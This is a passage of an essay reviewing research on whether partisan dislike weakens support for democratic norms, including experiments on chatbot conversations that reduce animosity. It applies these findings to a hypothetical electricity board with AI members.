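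All six groups expect more harm than good, and about 8 in 10 Americans want humans to stay in control. This broad agreement fits a human/machine divide better than anything else in the data, because a campaign against AI representation could probably appeal to most of the electorate from the start. But people can want to stay in control of machines without wishing them ill, and the polls contain little sign that people would accept a loss to hold AI systems back. The divides that pollsters can measure today are between humans, over who should govern AI, who will lose work to it and who has to live next to a data centre.

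## What does mutual dislike do to a democracy?

Even if people came to dislike AI systems as much as partisans dislike each other, an electricity board with AI members could keep working as long as everyone followed its rules. It would be in trouble if people accepted rule-breaking as a way to beat the other side. Suppose the AI members won a vote on rates, a court upheld it, and the human chair ignored the ruling. Residents who disliked the AI members might re-elect her anyway. No experiment has tested this with AI systems. Political scientists have studied why voters tolerate rule-breaking by their own party, but they disagree about how much of that tolerance comes from dislike of the other party.

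### Why dislike might weaken the rules

People accept defeat more easily when their opponents seem mistaken than when they seem dangerous. Kokkonen and Harteveld, in *Affective polarization, democratic norms, and support for elite transgression*, discuss how seeing opponents as enemies could lead citizens to disregard their opponents' rights and want to win by any means. A voter who thinks the other party will ruin the country may see her own side's cheating as the lesser evil.

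Parties also argue about the rules themselves. According to Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, partisans who strongly dislike the other side follow their own party's lead. They oppose particular constitutional protections while their party is in power and support them when it is out of power. An earlier version, *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Support for Democratic Norms?*, concluded more cautiously that dislike "does not necessarily undermine" support for norms. Both conclusions are defensible, because the losing side defends the protections that the winning side wants to drop. But a government can ignore its opponents' complaints more easily than those of its own voters, so this pattern would weaken the protections when they matter most.

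### How many voters punish rule-breaking?

Graham and Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020) tested whether Americans would reject a candidate who violated democratic principles. In 2018, 1,691 people each made 16 choices between two invented state legislature candidates whose party, policies and personal details varied randomly. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents had recognised such practices as undemocratic, so ignorance does not explain their choices.

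The table shows how much of the vote a candidate lost by taking an undemocratic position.

| Choices included | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All pairs of candidates | 11.7 |
| Pairs with party and policy combinations typical of real elections | 3.5 |
| Voters who saw little policy difference between the candidates | 12.9 |
| Voters who strongly preferred one candidate's policies | 3.0 |

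Only about 13 percent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if that meant voting for the other party. A party with 60 percent of a district's voters could lose that share of them and still win with 52 percent of the vote (0.60 × 0.87), if everyone else stayed loyal. Supporters of both parties punished the other side's candidates for such positions more readily than their own. Voters also punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than violations of democratic principles.

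These were hypothetical elections, but Graham and Svolik found something similar in a real one. In 2017, the day before a special election in Montana for a US House seat, a candidate assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by absentee ballot, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

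Graham and Svolik explain such results with a model in which a candidate's value to a voter is

−α(x − p)² − δM

Here *x* is the voter's ideal policy and *p* is the candidate's. The weight α is how much the voter cares about policy, and δ is how much she cares about democracy. *M* is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 for a democratic one. Voters within δ/(2αd) of the midpoint between the two candidates' policies will always choose the more democratic candidate, where *d* is the distance between those policies. If α is 8, δ is 2 and *d* is 0.4, this group extends 0.31 to either side of the midpoint. If the candidates move twice as far apart, it extends only 0.16, even though voters care about democracy as much as before.

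The experiment measured party loyalty and policy distance, not how voters felt about their opponents, so it shows that voters excuse rule-breaking when they have a lot to lose if the other side wins. Dislike might make them excuse more, but testing this requires changing how much people dislike each other.

### What happens when dislike falls?

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood's *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (2023) reports five experiments with 12,341 people. The main method was a trust game in which participants had a good or bad experience with someone from the other party. According to the Polarization Research Lab, one design also varied whether members of Congress had voted along party lines or with the other side. Instead of the game, the fifth experiment used several exercises that corrected false beliefs about the other party's supporters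 and asked participants to think about a friend among them.

Broockman and colleagues estimate that they improved participants' attitudes to people from the other party enough to reverse the equivalent of three decades of growing dislike. They found no evidence that this changed participants' support for democratic norms or their judgments of politicians.

In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022) tested three exercises with 8,385 people. Participants thought of a friend from the other party, learned that its supporters were less extreme than they believed, or saw warm interactions between people from the two parties. The exercises reduced dislike of the other party. But as Scientific American reports, neither the friendship exercise nor the correction made people less willing to vote for undemocratic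 candidates, sacrifice democratic principles or support political violence.

In 2024, the same group (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu) published a much larger comparison, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, which measured both outcomes for every treatment. Nearly all the treatments reduced animosity, but only some reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective treatments differed between the two outcomes. So anti-democratic attitudes can change, but making people like each other more is not a reliable way to change them.

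Newer evidence from outside the United States suggests the opposite. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment with about 18,000 people in nine countries. Some participants read that supporters of their favourite party and their least-liked party have a lot in common, and then listed at least three similarities. On average, they rated the opposing party's supporters nearly 4 degrees warmer than the control group did. They were also less willing to discriminate against those supporters, and more supportive of everyone's right to vote and the opposing party's right to contest elections. Their support for aggression against opponents did not change.

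Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that polarization clearly causes intolerance and weakens support for democratic norms. The results by country are less clear. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, people felt warmer towards their opponents and became more supportive of democratic rights or compromise. In Italy they also felt warmer, but some attitudes became less democratic. In Brazil, support for undemocratic norms fell slightly even though feelings towards opponents did not change, so the exercise may work partly by making opponents seem less threatening or by hinting at the desired answer. The exercise had no effect on norms in the United States, but this is weak evidence against a causal link because Americans' ratings of their opponents rose only about 3 degrees, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

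Researchers also disagree about what the experiments should have measured. *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms*, a 2024 working paper, attributes the earlier null results to the usual measure of antipathy and reports that, with a new measure, antipathy does reduce support for democratic fair play. Vanagt, in *From Partisan Hearts to Cynical Minds*, suggests instead that dislike is a symptom of other factors that also influence support for democracy. For example, people who follow politics closely might dislike their opponents more and also care more about democratic rules, so the two effects could cancel out.

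A few minutes of warmer feelings also can't undo what decades of hostility may have done to parties and politicians. But if support for democratic rules depended strongly on feelings towards opponents, the American experiments should have changed that support at least a little. The review *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?* likewise found little evidence of a direct link, though it suggests that dislike has probably made governing harder. On the electricity board, dislike might similarly stall decisions before it led anyone to ignore a court.

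### Can chatbots reduce dislike between people?

Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025, reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants gave their views on four disputed issues, including gun regulation and the war in Ukraine. A chatbot, openly labelled as AI, then argued against them on the issue where their view was most extreme. One version argued bluntly. Another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. In the control condition, the chatbot instead had a pleasant conversation with participants about firefighters.

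Compared with the firefighter conversation, both the blunt chatbot and the one that listened made participants' views less extreme, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The style of arguing made no detectable difference to this, but it did affect how people felt about humans who disagreed with them. The chatbot that listened made those feelings warmer, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the firefighter conversation and 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot. People who talked to it were also more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them than those who met the blunt chatbot. The firefighter conversation was friendly too, so friendliness alone doesn't explain the improvement. The blunt chatbot seems to have made feelings colder than they would have been without any political conversation.

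In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats who talked for ten minutes with a chatbot representing a Republican gave Republicans an average warmth rating of 29 degrees, compared with 17 among those who discussed cats and dogs or played Space Invaders. Hruschka and Appel took these ratings right after the conversation. A later experiment suggests that such warmth fades quickly, as most of a similar gain had disappeared within a week.

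*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment with 811 people in which a chatbot that argued for moderate views on American support for Ukraine reduced polarization of opinion by about 20 percentage points. The effect persisted a month later, but the chatbot had little influence on most measures of dislike. But the control chatbot had confirmed participants' existing views, so part of the difference may come from the control group becoming more extreme.

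A single conversation can still change what people do next. *Synthetic Contact* also gave participants a choice between talking to a real opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for three minutes. After talking to a chatbot from the other side, 67 percent chose the opponent, compared with 61 percent after the conversation about cats and dogs. This matters for everyday relations, but these chatbot studies mainly measured feelings, opinions and willingness to talk. The American experiments on norms give little reason to expect that support for democratic rules would improve too.

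### What carries over to AI members?

Graham and Svolik's result carries over most easily, because it requires only candidates and something at stake. If AI systems wanted very different electricity rates from households, a resident might keep voting for the chair who ignored the court even if she didn't dislike machines at all. She might do the same if the ruling had favoured factory owners. It doesn't matter whether the two sides share families or can change places. Her vote would depend on how much she had to give up to oppose the chair, which would be little if another human candidate offered the same rates and promised to obey the court, but could be a lot if the only alternative sided with the data centres.

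Kingzette and colleagues' finding depends on parties taking turns in government, so that each party's supporters spend some years wanting the protections they found inconvenient while in power. If humans permanently held seven of the nine seats on the board, they would never have this experience, and the two AI members would depend on protections that the majority never needed. If voters were also split seven to two and otherwise voted for their own kind, about 36 percent of humans would have to defect to defeat a human candidate who broke the rules. That is almost three times the share who would abandon their own party in Graham and Svolik's experiment.

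A fixed majority can still govern with the minority, though. Berntzen and colleagues cite research in which parties came to dislike each other less after governing together in a coalition. If majorities on the board regularly included both humans and AI systems, each side would sometimes win with the other's help. That could replace some of the restraint that comes from taking turns, but the only evidence for it comes from coalitions between parties.

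A party that loses an election can also spend the next few years winning over the other side's voters, which gives it a peaceful way to recover. Humans who feared the influence of AI members could not persuade them to become human, so they might try to reduce the number of AI seats instead. But they could still win a vote by persuading AI members on the issue itself. An AI member that came to favour lower household bills would be just as useful to households as a human who did. The fact that nobody can switch between the human and AI sides is therefore most dangerous if each side always votes together.

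Some remedies for dislike depend on what the two sides share. One exercise asks partisans to think about a friend from the other party, so it requires them to have such a friend. Some people are fond of a chatbot, but that fondness may not extend to AI systems as a political group. If the exercise doesn't work between humans and AI systems, that might not matter much for democratic rules, since it did not improve attitudes to democracy among partisans.

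Listing similarities warmed people in several countries towards their political opponents, but it could backfire with AI. People who read about how capable robots had become were more likely to feel that the difference between humans and machines was disappearing, and felt threatened by it. A resident who had to list what she shared with an AI member might become more uneasy.

Correcting false beliefs about the other side would not require shared families or workplaces, but it would require knowing what that side wants. In *Synthetic Contact*, Democrats thought Republicans cared much less about buying environmentally friendly products than they did, which the researchers knew because they had asked real Republicans. The chatbot representing a Republican was also less supportive than real Republicans, at 3.1 on a 5-point scale compared with 3.7, but it was closer to the truth than Democrats'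 beliefs were. Asking AI systems what they want would not be as simple a check, because their answers depend on their instructions. The AI members' voting records would be a better guide than interviews.

A chatbot that improves relations between Democrats and Republicans belongs to neither party, but one that makes people feel warmer towards AI systems is promoting its own side, and perhaps the company that built it. People might reasonably discount what it tells them. A human mediator, or a system both sides had agreed on, would avoid some of this problem.

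Surveys of attitudes toward AI systems would need to define "anti-democratic" carefully. The nine-country experiment counted opposition to universal suffrage or to another party's right to contest elections as undemocratic, because the people concerned already had those rights. AI systems have no vote, so opposing their representation today violates no one's established rights. Ignoring their votes after a legislature had lawfully given them seats would be a much closer equivalent. A survey that treated the two as the same would mistake a view about who should belong to the political community for a willingness to break democratic rules.

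Researchers could adapt Graham and Svolik's experiment to test whether the line between humans and machines has an effect beyond that of the stakes. Participants would choose between human candidates for the electricity board, one of whom promised to ignore a court ruling. Researchers would vary whether the ruling protected AI members, factory owners or members of the opposing political party, while keeping the effect on household bills the same. If the candidate lost fewer votes for defying a ruling that protected AI members than for defying one that protected factory owners, participants would be treating the rules as less binding towards machines. Asking them how much they disliked each group, and whether they thought it was entitled to a seat, would help to show whether dislike or doubt about that entitlement explained the difference.
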